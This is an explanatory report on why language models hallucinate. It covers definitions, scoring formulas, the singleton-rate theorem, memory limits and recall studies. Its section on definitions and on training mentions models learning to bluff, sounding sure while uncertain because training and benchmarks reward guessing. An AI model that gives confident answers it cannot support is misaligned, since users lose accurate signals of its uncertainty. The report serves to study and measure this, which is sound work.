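# Why language models still hallucinate: across domains, after fine-tuning and at the frontier

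## What counts as a hallucination, and how it is counted

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting, one small piece at a time, what is likely to come next. ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek run on such models. The models sometimes write fluent but false statements, which researchers call hallucinations.

In November 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked three leading chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), their *Nature* paper, which came largely out of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, reports the answers. ChatGPT replied that one of the most common meanings was "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth". Claude gave "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund", which does not abbreviate to PGGB, and added a stock exchange listing. DeepSeek began with "Of course!" and gave "Perfect Guard Group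 Buy". A correct answer would have been the Production Guild of Great Britain. None of the three searched the web, asked for context or said it did not know.

Kalai and colleagues define hallucinations as confident, plausible falsehoods. The sections below use a slightly wider definition, in which a hallucination is a plausible false or unsupported statement that a model presents without due qualification. "Unsupported" covers cases where the model departed from a document it was working from. The definition excludes abstention, where the model declines to answer or says "I don't know", and honest hedges such as "I'm not sure, but possibly".

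Researchers have used the word more loosely than this. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. They also surveyed 24 of the first authors. Twenty-three thought that researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, and four had done so in their own work. This affects how to read older results, because when Kim and colleagues re-ran published detection methods, the methods flagged openly uncertain replies more often than confident errors, which give the reader no warning.

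### Three kinds

**False answers from memory.** PGGB was a closed-book question, meaning the model had to answer from its weights, the numbers adjusted during training, without documents or search. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the same failure with a model that praises the unique collections of novels at Storyhouse, a Hong Kong bookstore that does not exist. In programming, the equivalent is a call to a function that does not exist.

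A false answer from memory does not prove that the model lacks the fact. Kim and colleagues propose checking by rewording the question without adding hints. If some rewording, instruction or sampling setting brings out the right answer, they call the error a semantic illusion, after the question of how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, which people answer with "two" even though they know it was Noah. If every version fails and the model never expresses doubt, they call the error a confabulation. The labels settle after about ten paraphrases, but a further paraphrase can still turn a confabulation into a semantic illusion, and never the reverse. The share of confabulations is therefore an upper bound on the knowledge that a model cannot reach.

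In the older sense of the word, a hallucination is **a claim that a supplied document does not support**. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces this sense to work on machine translation, where it meant output unrelated to the source sentence, and then to automatic summarization. In one of the paper's examples, a news article reports that a company's revenue missed analysts' expectations, but the model writes in its summary that the company exceeded them.

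When a model is asked to answer from a document, even a true answer counts as a hallucination if it contradicts the document. Bang and colleagues describe a document that places the 2024 Summer Olympics in Cape Town. A model that answers "Paris" when asked where the document says the Games took place has hallucinated, even though they were in Paris. Liu and colleagues use a passage that gives Sherlock Holmes's address. A model that replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address is correct about the world but contradicts the passage. They conclude that researchers must specify what the output should agree with, what the model could see, and which source takes priority in a conflict before they can count hallucinations. Hallucination rates for summaries and for general-knowledge questions therefore measure different things, and a model may improve on one while getting worse on the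 other.

**Citations that are invented or do not support the claim.** *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) is a test built on long conversations about law, research, medicine and programming. For every cited claim, it checks whether the source exists as described and whether its content supports the claim ("content grounding"). One model correctly cited a real paper on SimpleQA, a well-known set of short factual questions, but said the questions covered time-sensitive knowledge. The paper requires answers that do not change over time, which a reader would find only by opening it.

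Invented references are easier to define. *CiteAudit* (2026), a benchmark for checking bibliographies, counts a reference as hallucinated if it looks plausible but no authoritative record matches all its essential details. Formatting errors do not count. Complete invention seems to be more common than partial corruption. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a hand count of 100 fabricated citations in papers from NeurIPS 2025, a large machine-learning conference, of which 66 were completely made up and 27 had some details corrupted.

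### Stale data and slips of reasoning

A model can also give a false answer because its training data is out of date. Suppose its training text ends in September 2023 and someone asks in late 2024 where the latest Summer Olympics took place. The model answers Tokyo, which agrees with its training text. Bang and colleagues class this as a factuality failure, not a hallucination, because they measure hallucination against the training text and the user's input, and factuality against the world.

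The distinction is sensible but hard to apply, because outsiders rarely see what a model was trained on. Fan and colleagues raise this difficulty and address it by making the model cite sources that a checker can open. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a closed-book test of 6,000 expert-level questions, compares answers with authoritative publications, so an outdated answer counts as wrong. This has little effect, because fewer than 2% of the questions in the original set first became answerable in 2025.

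A reasoning slip is an error in working out an answer. Fan and colleagues give 1+1=3 as an example and exclude it from hallucination. Kalai and colleagues, however, count a miscounted letter ("There are 3 Ls in SPELL") as a hallucination, which they attribute to models processing text in chunks rather than letter by letter. This disagreement is about definition, so no experiment will settle it. From here on, this report counts errors of arithmetic, counting and logic as hallucinations only when the study under discussion does.

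Liu and colleagues add a distinction for models that act, for example by operating a web browser. They separate planning errors, in which the model reads the page correctly but chooses a poor action, from hallucinations, such as trying to click a "Submit" button that is not on the page. They would also not count as hallucinations the errors of a model that is uncertain but has learned from training to sound sure. That exclusion is difficult to maintain because their own formal test depends only on whether a visible claim is false, so false claims made by bluffing still count as hallucinations. Training that rewards bluffing is also one of the main explanations for why hallucination continues, so leaving bluffs out would exclude much of the problem.

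### From training to deployment

Explanations of hallucination differ largely in which stage of a model's development they trace it to. Developers begin with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a fragment of one) across a very large body of text and acquires most of its factual knowledge. In supervised fine-tuning, or SFT, developers train it further on example prompts paired with the answers they want. In reinforcement learning, or RL, the model writes its own answers, a person or a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes using RL to train models that work through a long internal chain of reasoning before they reply. Testing runs alongside the other stages in practice. Developers compare versions of a model by their benchmark scores, and Kalai and colleagues argue that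 these scores steer the choice of data, architecture and algorithms, so flawed scoring can lead to a flawed model. In deployment, people use the model, often with a search engine or a store of documents attached, and it writes answers far longer than most tests ask for.

### Counting short answers

Two hypothetical models receive the same 100 closed-book questions. Model A gets 60 right and 30 wrong, and skips 10. Model B gets 45 right and 5 wrong, and skips 50.

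| Measure | Calculation | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | right ÷ all questions | 60% | 45% |
| Share wrong | wrong ÷ all questions | 30% | 5% |
| Hallucination rate | wrong ÷ all questions not answered correctly | 30 ÷ 40 = 75% | 5 ÷ 55 = 9% |
| Net score | right minus wrong, per 100 questions | 30 | 40 |

A leaderboard that ranks by accuracy puts A first. Every other row favors B.

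The table's hallucination rate and net score follow Jackson and colleagues. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), the current version of their test, uses the same two formulas. The real test also has a category for partly correct answers. If the heating value of coal coke is 24.8 million Btu per short ton, "25" is partly correct and "28.0" is incorrect. With *c* correct, *p* partly correct and *i* incorrect answers, and *a* abstentions, the hallucination rate is *i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*), and the net score is 100 × (*c* − *i*) / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*).

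The hallucination rate is the share of questions a model failed to get right that it answered wrongly rather than skipped. A's 75% therefore does not mean that three quarters of its answers were false. A gave 90 answers and 30 were wrong, or one in three; B gave 50 and 5 were wrong, or one in ten. Because the denominator shrinks as a model learns more, a model can have a high rate while making few errors. A third model with 90 right, 8 wrong and 2 skipped would have a hallucination rate of 80%, worse than A's, although it answered only 8 questions in 100 wrongly. A model that skipped every question would have a rate of zero but be useless. Its net score would also be zero, which would have placed it fourth among the 36 models that Jackson and colleagues first tested.

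The net score assumes that one wrong answer cancels one right answer. If a wrong answer loses *L* points, A scores 60 − 30*L* and B scores 45 − 5*L*, so they tie at *L* = 0.6. A is the better choice when the penalty is lower than that, which is reasonable for a pub quiz but not for drug doses. No single figure can establish which model hallucinates "more", so a report has to give both accuracy and some measure of wrong answers.

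### Counting long answers

A long answer is rarely entirely right or entirely wrong, so evaluators break it into claims and check each one. Fan and colleagues calculate a claim-level hallucination rate for law, research and medicine by dividing the number of hallucinated claims by the number of claims they could extract and verify. Two postgraduates needed around ten hours to check a little over 120 claims from ten answers, and they agreed on about 93% of the verdicts. A difference of a percentage point or two between models may therefore mean little.

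The alternative is a response-level rate, the share of answers with at least one error, which can be far higher than the share of claims that are false. If each claim independently has a 5% chance of being false, an answer with 20 claims has a 64% chance of containing at least one falsehood (1 − 0.95²⁰). In OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart covering models from 2024 and 2025, o3 got 12.7% of its claims wrong and made at least one major error in 22.0% of its responses. Its responses averaged nearly nine claims, so if errors were independent, about 70% of responses would have contained at least one. The reported rate is lower partly because the chart counts only major errors at the response level, and probably also because errors cluster in the same responses.

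The choice of questions matters as much as the formula. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI computed a response-level rate on conversations that users had flagged for factual errors in earlier models. This set was deliberately hard, so the rate does not estimate how often ordinary conversations contain factual errors. Sometimes readers learn almost nothing about the test. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra gave the model's hallucination rate as 4.2%, then 2% within hours, then 4.2% again. OpenAI attributed such changes to noise and fixes. Two Stanford researchers told Forlini that the accompanying technical document did not give the number of test items.

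### What needs explaining

Hallucination is considered persistent for three reasons. Errors recur across fields, including law, medicine and programming, even after developers add fixes such as search. The best configuration that Fan and colleagues tested still had a hallucination rate of about 30% with web search switched on. False answers also return after fine-tuning, sometimes to questions that the model had answered correctly before, and they remain in larger models that contain much more knowledge than their predecessors.

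Kalai and colleagues themselves note that hallucination rates have fallen substantially since the early models, and Artificial Analysis's current AA-Omniscience page lists two versions of Google's Gemini 4 with hallucination rates of just 4%. The following sections test each observation against the evidence, beginning with pretraining, where a model can learn to make false statements even from text that contains no errors.

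## Why pretraining produces false statements even from true data

Large training corpora contain errors and half-truths, and a model that learns to predict such text will repeat some of them. Even if careful filtering removed them all, the model would still hallucinate. In their *Nature* paper, Kalai and colleagues assume a training text with no false statements and prove that a model fitted well to it will still generate false statements. The proof holds even if the text contains many examples of "I don't know". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gave a first version of the proof.

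A model can avoid false statements entirely by answering "I don't know" to everything or by reciting training documents at random. But both kinds of model predict new text poorly, so the proof has to connect errors with good prediction. It does this through an easier task, judging whether a finished statement is valid.

### From writing statements to judging them

Any language model can be used to classify statements as valid or erroneous, because it assigns a probability to every possible text. A statement counts as valid if its probability is above a chosen threshold, and as an error otherwise.

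Kalai and colleagues imagine testing this judge on a mixture. Half of the test items are valid statements, which turn up as often as they do in the training text. The other half are plausible errors, all equally likely. The theorem needs a few symbols:

- *V* is the set of valid statements, including "I don't know", and *E* is the set of plausible errors. |*V*| and |*E*| are the sizes of the two sets.
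- *p* is the probability distribution of the training text, which gives no probability to errors. *q* is the model's distribution.
- *G* is the generative error rate, meaning the probability that the model writes an error when it generates text.
- *M* is the misclassification rate, meaning the share of the test mixture that the judge labels wrongly when the threshold is 1/|*E*|.
- *T* is the set of statements to which the model gives a probability above that threshold, and *δ* is the gap between *q*(*T*) and *p*(*T*), the total probabilities that the model and the training text place on *T*.

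Theorem 1 is then

*G* ≥ 2*M* − |*V*|/|*E*| − *δ*.

The judge can go wrong by accepting an error or rejecting a valid statement, and the proof handles these cases separately. Each error makes up 1/(2|*E*|) of the test. The judge accepts an error only if the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|, so each accepted error adds at least twice as much to the model's error rate as to the judge's misclassification rate.

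Rejected valid statements make up half as large a share of the test as they do of the training text. If *δ* is small, the model places about as much probability below the threshold as the training text does. Very little of this probability can be on valid statements, because each of them gets at most 1/|*E*| and together they get at most |*V*|/|*E*|. The rest must be on errors. Adding the two cases gives the theorem.

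The theorem's lower bound can be very close to the actual error rate. For example, a model with no information about a stranger's date of birth might give each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. The threshold is 1/364, so the judge rejects every date, including the true one. The true date makes up half of the test, so *M* is 50%. No date has a probability above the threshold, so *δ* is zero. The theorem gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, and the actual rate is 364/365. Both round to 99.73%.

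The theorem has the same form when the model answers prompts, except that the ratio |*V*|/|*E*| becomes the largest number of valid answers to any prompt divided by the smallest number of possible errors for any prompt. For birthdays the ratio is 2/364, because the right date and "I don't know" are both valid and the other 364 dates are errors.

### Why next-token training makes a model calibrated

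Theorem 1 is informative only if *δ* is small, and the argument that *δ* is small after pretraining depends on calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she gives a 30% chance of rain. Similarly, a language model is calibrated if the probabilities it gives its answers match how often they are right. The theorem requires much less than full calibration, because *δ* compares the model with the training text at only one threshold.

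In pretraining, developers minimize the cross-entropy loss, the average of −log *q*(*x*) over the training text. The loss is low when the model gives high probability to text that occurs. Suppose a model places 70% of its probability above the threshold, *q*(*T*), but only 60% of the training text, *p*(*T*), lies there. If we multiply the probability of everything above the threshold by a factor *s* and rescale so that the total is 1 again, the slope of the loss at *s* = 1 is *q*(*T*) − *p*(*T*), here 0.1, so a factor slightly below 1 lowers the loss. The size of that slope is *δ*. Training should find such a simple improvement, at least in a model flexible enough to make the adjustment.

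So far this applies only to strings, and "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings with the same meaning. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled many answers to each question, grouped them by meaning, and checked whether the most common answer was right as often as its share of the samples implied. They used models of 0.5 billion to 70 billion parameters and four sets of questions. Base models, which have had only pretraining, were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. The paper's explanation extends the same reasoning about easy improvements, but requires that a model can predict, before it starts writing, how likely its answer is to mean "Paris". The paper proves one step of this explanation and gives only partial proofs of the others, though the experiments agree with it.

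Models were no longer well calibrated after instruction tuning with reinforcement learning, or when they reasoned at length before answering. OpenAI had observed something similar in GPT-4, whose probabilities on multiple-choice questions were well calibrated before reinforcement learning and much less so afterward.

A calibrated model can predict text well and still generate false statements. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) illustrates this with a sentence about a woman who had a tuna sandwich for lunch. A phone keyboard should suggest "sandwich" after "tuna" because the word often follows. But a model that freely composes such sentences, with a name, a restaurant and a day, will nearly always describe a lunch that never happened. Similarly, giving each date a probability of 1/365 is an accurate forecast of a stranger's birthday, but when the model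 answers, the reader sees a single date with no sign of how uncertain the forecast was.

### Facts that follow no pattern

For some facts, the theorem gives a number. Kalai and colleagues consider questions that each have one correct answer, picked at random from a fixed list and independently of every other answer. Birthdays roughly fit this description, since knowing a thousand people's birthdays doesn't help predict another person's. Spelling is different because it has patterns that a model can learn and apply to words that are rare in its training data.

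If the answer to such a question never appeared in training, the judge can do no better than chance, because the trained model cannot depend on that answer, which could just as well have been drawn after training. The judge's expected misclassification rate on these questions is one half, which the factor of 2 in Theorem 1 doubles to 1. The model's error rate is therefore at least about the probability that a new example asks for a fact absent from the training data.

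Statisticians call that probability the missing mass, and Alan Turing found a way to estimate it from the sample alone. A training example is new relative to the rest of the training set only if its fact appears exactly once. Such facts are called singletons, and their share of the examples therefore estimates how often the next example will be new. The singleton rate *sr* is the number of singletons, excluding abstentions, divided by the number of training examples *N*.

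With a probability of at least 99%, the error rate then satisfies

*G* ≥ *sr* − 2/|*E*| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*,

where |*E*| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. The third term covers bad luck in sampling. In the supplementary proof, Kalai and colleagues derive it as 6 ln(300*N*)/√*N*, and 6 ln 300 rounds up to 35. They also construct a perfectly calibrated model whose error rate is at most *sr* − *sr*/(|*E*| + 1) + 13/√*N*, with |*E*| here the largest number of wrong answers, so the floor cannot be raised much.

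For birthdays there are 364 wrong dates. Suppose that 20% of the examples are singletons and *δ* is zero.

| | One million examples | One billion examples |
|---|---|---|
| Singleton rate | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| Minus 2/364 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Minus sampling term | 11.8% | 0.5% |
| Guaranteed minimum error rate | 7.7% | 18.9% |
| Maximum for the constructed model | 21.2% | 20.0% |

The usual summary, that a 20% singleton rate means at least 20% hallucinations, is thus accurate only for very large training sets. At that singleton rate, the guaranteed minimum drops to zero with fewer than about 330,000 examples. The proof therefore leaves open whether models trained on fewer examples hallucinate less, but it doesn't show that they do.

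The singleton rate is a share of examples, not of people. If 800 of 1,000 training examples about birthdays concern a few celebrities and the other 200 each concern a different person mentioned only once, the rate is 20%, even though those 200 people are nearly everyone in the data. The errors need not be about these 200 people. The constructed model memorizes every birthday it was given, including those that appeared once, and errs only on people whose birthdays were missing. Singletons matter because they indicate how many such people there are.

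The constructed model also shows why adding "I don't know" to the training text does not solve the problem. Suppose that people in the text answer a certain kind of question nine times out of ten and say "I don't know" the other time. A calibrated model that lacks the answer will do the same, abstaining a tenth of the time and otherwise picking a date at random. It has learned how often people abstain, which doesn't help it decide when it should.

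Kalai and Vempala had proved the original version of this bound, without prompts or abstentions, for what they call arbitrary facts. Systematic facts, such as 572 < 120,523, follow from rules, and they found no statistical reason for a model to get these wrong. They also gave reasons to expect many singletons even in a corpus as large as the web. Developers remove duplicates, and minutes of public meetings are full of details that appear nowhere else. In data that follow a power law, as word frequencies do, a constant fraction of the distinct items often appears only once, even as the dataset grows. More text would then keep adding singletons, but their share of all examples, which determines the lower bound, can still fall as common items are repeated.

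### Models that represent a concept badly

A model may also misclassify because it cannot represent the pattern, even if it has all the data it needs. Trigram models, common in the 1980s and 1990s, predicted each word from the two before it. Kalai and colleagues give such a model two prompts, "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", which should end with "her mind" and "his mind". Both prompts end in the same two words, so the model has to treat them alike, and it will be wrong at least half the time if the prompts are equally common. Training on more text would not fix this, but a longer context would help because it could include the word that differs.

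Letter counting has a similar explanation. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, and it answered "2" or "3" each time. The model received the word in chunks such as D, EEP, SEE and K. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason before answering, spelled the word out letter by letter and reached the correct answer, 1. Since the two models presumably had similar training data, the difference suggests that the error came from how the word was represented. Reasoning can help with that kind of error, but it can't supply a missing fact such as a stranger's birthday.

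The singleton account does not explain invented book and article references. Authors want readers to find their work, so even an uncited paper usually appears on a personal web page, in a CV and in several indexes. The singleton rate for references should therefore be low, and the bound close to zero. Kalai and Vempala conclude that pretraining gives no statistical reason to invent references, yet invented references are among the best-known hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less well than a database would.

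Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, turn that suggestion into a theory of limited memory. They remove missing data from the problem by counting every statement outside a finite list of known facts as false, so the model only has to recognize what is on the list. They prove that when facts are very rare among plausible statements, the memory required per fact, in bits, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's confidence scores for facts and its scores for non-facts. This divergence measures how different the two sets of scores are.

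If a model accepts every real reference and a share *ε* of fake ones, the divergence is log₂(1/*ε*) bits per real reference. That is 6.6 bits if the model accepts one fake in 100, and about 20 if it accepts one in a million. If there are a million real titles among a billion plausible ones, a model that accepts one fake in 100 would accept about ten million fakes, or ten for each real title.

When a model has too little memory, it minimizes the kind of loss used in training by being confident about all the facts and equally confident about some of the non-facts. Forgetting at random or being unsure about everything would give a higher loss. Guo and Li found this tendency in small models trained on random strings and in larger pretrained models that they fine-tuned on ISBNs, the numbers that identify books. This is only indirect evidence about invented references, because an ISBN is not a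 citation. But the theory predicts confident errors about things that appeared many times in the training data, which the singleton bound cannot predict.

Guo and Li argue that even a model with billions of parameters may not have room for every title, because grammar and reasoning compete for the same capacity and reduce the training loss more, which leaves less for isolated facts. *The Cost of Compression* (2026) argues similarly that, in question answering, too small a memory makes a model unreliable even on facts it was trained on. The paper presents compression as a separate mechanism from missing coverage, not as a complete theory. *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* (2026) also treats the statistical and memory-based accounts as complementary. That seems right, since errors about an obituary published once and errors about a famous book title need different explanations.

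### Tests of the singleton relation

Miao and Kearns ran the most direct test in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025). ("Monofact" is Kalai and Vempala's word for a singleton.) They took film facts from IMDb, each with an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year, and varied how often each fact was repeated. They then trained bigram models, which predict each item from the one before, on samples of 10,000. As the singleton rate rose from 0 to 100%, the hallucination rate increased almost linearly from about 0 to about 50%.

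A 50% hallucination rate on data containing only singletons does not necessarily violate the bound, because the bound subtracts miscalibration, which also increased with the singleton rate. Miao and Kearns did not strictly test whether the bound held. They found that the exact coefficients varied with the model and the data, so they claim only the direction of the relation.

They then fine-tuned four small transformers, the type of network behind current chatbots, on invented biographies with singleton rates from 15.5% to 99.8%. Models again hallucinated more when the training data had less repetition. They also tested the calibration term by deliberately miscalibrating a model. When they repeated 5% of the examples ten times late in training, at a singleton rate of about 28%, hallucination in T5-Small fell by roughly 40%. Accuracy held steady, although ordinary training would have continued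 to improve it.

The intervention worked less well in the two GPT-2 models, whose design is closer to today's chatbots. Late repetition increased their hallucination, and early repetition reduced it by only 8–10%. All four models are tiny by current standards, and the transformer experiments used fine-tuning rather than pretraining from scratch. The results support the mechanism but can't be used to estimate the singleton floor of a frontier model. The paper's reviewers, A.K. of OpenAI and S.S.V. of Georgia Tech, share the initials and affiliations of Kalai and Vempala, so the review was probably not independent of the theory.

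Kalai and Vempala treat all unseen statements as equally likely to be true, which makes almost any new statement false. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) challenges this assumption because it would make discovery practically impossible. In science, known results make some untested claims much more plausible than others. If each of these plausible claims has a probability between *α* and *β* of being true, a model that generates them will make, on average, between *α*/(1 − *α*) and *β*/(1 − *β*) discoveries per hallucination. At a probability of one half, it makes one discovery per hallucination.

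Uzunoglu and colleagues trained models to propose chemical formulas and changes to DNA sequences, then compared the proposals with results published after the models' training data ended. Higher singleton rates consistently led to more discoveries. The effect weakened when repeated training made the models less calibrated, as the theory predicts. A high singleton rate therefore leads a model to generate outputs that are not in its training data, and these are more likely to be false in a subject with almost no structure, such as birthdays.

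### Whether hallucination is inevitable

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, reach a much broader conclusion with a different argument. They define hallucination as any disagreement between a model and a "ground truth" function that gives the one correct output for every input. Their proof uses diagonalization, the method Georg Cantor used to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. They list all models of a given kind, at every stage of training, and all possible questions. They then define the truth so that the correct answer to the first question differs from the first model's answer, the correct answer to the second differs from the second model's, and so on. Every model in the list therefore gets at least one question wrong.

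A small change to the argument gives every model infinitely many errors. If the correct answer to the nth question differs from the answers of the first n models in the list, then the tenth model is wrong on the tenth question and every later question. The argument doesn't depend on the model's design or training data.

Xu and colleagues' proof is valid, but it explains little about actual hallucinations, because it constructs the truth solely to contradict the models. Their practical examples are problems that require too much computation, such as listing every string of a given length made from two characters, whereas the full name behind an acronym is easy to look up. They acknowledge that their result does not explain hallucinations on problems within a model's computing ability, and that the theorem does not apply to models that can consult outside knowledge. It also does not apply to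 a model that never answers. They argue that a model that answers even some unfamiliar questions will hallucinate in some formal world, though this need not be the actual world.

In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) object that infinitely many errors may still be rare. For example, a model might fail on every question longer than a million words. There are infinitely many such questions, but hardly anyone will ever ask one. They prove that, with enough good training data and a suitable algorithm, the probability of hallucination can be made as close to zero as one likes, even though Xu and colleagues' theorem still holds. They conclude that failures in practice come from the model's data or algorithm.

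For facts without a pattern, "enough" data means a record of nearly every fact that someone might ask about. The singleton rate measures how far a corpus falls short of that, so Suzuki and colleagues' result is compatible with the singleton bound. The bound is more useful than their result for a model trained on a finite sample of the web.

Kalai and Vempala warn against reading the singleton bound as proof that hallucination is inevitable, and their paper's title limits the claim to calibrated models. In the 2025 version, Kalai and colleagues describe a simple system that never hallucinates because it answers a fixed set of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator, and otherwise replies "I don't know". OpenAI's web summary of their work, *Why language models hallucinate*, also says that hallucinations are not inevitable, because models can abstain when uncertain.

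The stranger's birthday shows how this fits with Theorem 1. Suppose the training text always gives the date, but later training has taught the model to answer "I don't know" whenever it has not memorized the date. The model now puts all its probability on a reply that never follows this question in the training text, so *δ* rises from 0 to 1 and the guaranteed minimum disappears. The model is now a more reliable source, even though it predicts its training text less well. Pretraining therefore explains how hallucinations arise, but not why they persist after later training, which Kalai and colleagues attribute largely to tests that reward guessing.

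The simple system with a database can check whether it holds an answer, but a neural network with limited memory has to rely on confidence scores, which may be just as high for some non-facts as for facts. Guo and Li show that, with the same memory, raising the confidence threshold for answering makes a model invent fewer facts but also refuse more questions that it could have answered correctly.

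## How a model recalls a fact, and how it misjudges what it knows

A model may give a false answer because it did not store the fact during pretraining, or because it stored the fact but fails to retrieve it. In either case it could still say "I don't know", so a hallucination also requires that the model not detect that it lacks a reliable answer. More data or a larger model may fill gaps in what is stored. Fixing retrieval failures requires better access to what the model already stores. Neither remedy necessarily teaches the model when to abstain.

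### Stored facts that a question does not bring out

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) counted missing facts and retrieval failures separately. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, which developers very probably include in their training data. They used two tasks to check whether a model had stored a fact. Both gave the model the article up to the point where the answer appears. One then asked it to continue the text, and the other asked it to answer a question placed after the text. They counted the fact as stored if more than half of the model's gradable answers to either task were right.

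To count as knowing the fact, the model had to pass a stricter test, answering each of four questions correctly more than half the time without the article. Two of the questions were direct and two were reversed. For the fact that Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, a direct question is where Oasis first played, and a reverse question is which famous band first played at the Boardwalk.

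Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, among the strongest of the 13 models in the study, had stored 95–98% of the facts. Yet they failed to recall 26–34% when they answered immediately, and 11–12% even when they reasoned first. In Google's smaller Gemma 3 family, increasing the model size from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters cut the share of missing facts from 85% to 23%, but many of the newly stored facts still could not be recalled.

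The models had the most trouble recalling rare facts. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most-viewed fifth of pages and 94.5% of those from the least-viewed fifth. Of the facts it had stored, it directly recalled 84.6% of the popular ones but only 63.3% of the rare ones. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of stored facts on direct questions and 74% on reverse ones. When the models could choose from a list of answers, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones, so the models seem to have stored the facts in both directions.

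The definitions widen the gap somewhat, because a fact counts as stored after one success but as known only after four. If a model passed each of the four questions 92% of the time, independently of the others, it would "know" only 72% of the facts. The four results are surely correlated, so the real effect is smaller, but not zero. Wikipedia facts also tend to appear in many other places, so the results are weak evidence about the singletons of the previous section, such as a birthday in a single obituary, which a model may well never have stored. The study prompted models only for an answer, so it measures how often recall fails, not how often a model would have abstained if allowed to.

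### Answers that a model can recognize but never writes

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, looked for unused knowledge inside the network. They gave three open models of 7–9 billion parameters about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, and sampled 1,000 answers to each. They scored every candidate answer in two ways. The external scores used only the model's output probabilities, including the probability that it would label a proposed answer "True". The internal score came from a probe, a simple classifier trained on separate questions, which used the network's intermediate activations to estimate whether an answer was correct.

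For each question, they define knowledge as

*K* = (pairs ranked correctly) / (all pairs),

where each pair consists of one correct and one incorrect answer, and the ranking is right if the correct answer has the higher score. One question asked which company makes the Volvo B58. It is a bus, but "B58" is also the name of a BMW engine. With two correct and four incorrect candidates, there are eight pairs. When Gemma 2 9B's probability of writing each answer determined the order, "BMW" came first and *K* was 3/8. The probability of "True" gave 5/8. The probe ranked all eight pairs correctly, even though the model had not written the reference answer, "Volvo Buses", once in 1,000 attempts.

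Across the three models, *K* was on average 40% higher with the probe than with the best external score. The gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama, which suggests that training or design affects how much of their knowledge models can express. On 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one even though the model had never produced the correct answer.

This is evidence that the information is present, but not that the model could use it unaided, since the probe had to be trained on labelled examples. When Gekhman and colleagues used the probe to pick the best of the 1,000 sampled answers, accuracy rose only from 21.2% to 23.7%. Perfect selection would have reached 44.3%, because that is how often the samples included a correct answer. The team did not test larger models because sampling took too much compute.

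### Why reasoning helps with simple questions

Reasoning helps models recall facts as well as do arithmetic, even though a question such as when someone joined a hall of fame has no steps to work through. Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that a reasoning model had stored but could not recall directly, compared with 5–20% of the facts it had not stored. That difference is hard to explain if reasoning mostly produces better guesses.

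In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested models whose reasoning can be switched on and off. They sampled up to 100 answers per question and measured how often at least one was right. Reasoning raised this figure for all three models on both question sets, and nearly doubled it in one case. Questions labelled as complex did not benefit more than simple ones.

Part of the effect comes from extra computation. The researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated to the same length. Accuracy rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% on one set of questions, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on the other. Real reasoning averaged 27.9% and 56.9%, so filler seems to account for most of the gain on a single answer. But over many attempts, no amount of filler matched real reasoning, and on the first set, results got worse with more than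 about 2,000 tokens of filler.

The rest depends on the content of the reasoning. When asked for the tenth king of Nepal, the model answered "Jitari Malla" without reasoning. With reasoning, it listed the kings in order and correctly named Birendra. The researchers then took the facts from that list, removed the one that gave the answer, and gave the model the others with reasoning turned off. It again answered correctly. When given filler of the same length instead, it named the seventh king. Related facts apparently make the missing one easier to retrieve, much as people can recall a forgotten name by thinking of things connected to it.

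The model generates these related facts itself, so they can be false. The team used a version of the model with web search to check every fact in the reasoning. On the first question set, 41.4% of answers were right when all the intermediate facts were true, and 26.4% when at least one was false. On the second, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. Harder questions probably produce more errors in both the intermediate facts and the final answers. Comparing attempts at the same question narrowed the gap but did not eliminate it.

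*Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (Ma and Hewitt, 2026) found that, by default, reasoning models don't recall facts as well as they could. Telling them to think step by step can still improve their answers to trivia questions, though they no longer need that instruction for mathematics. Reinforcement learning can also train them to recall facts better.

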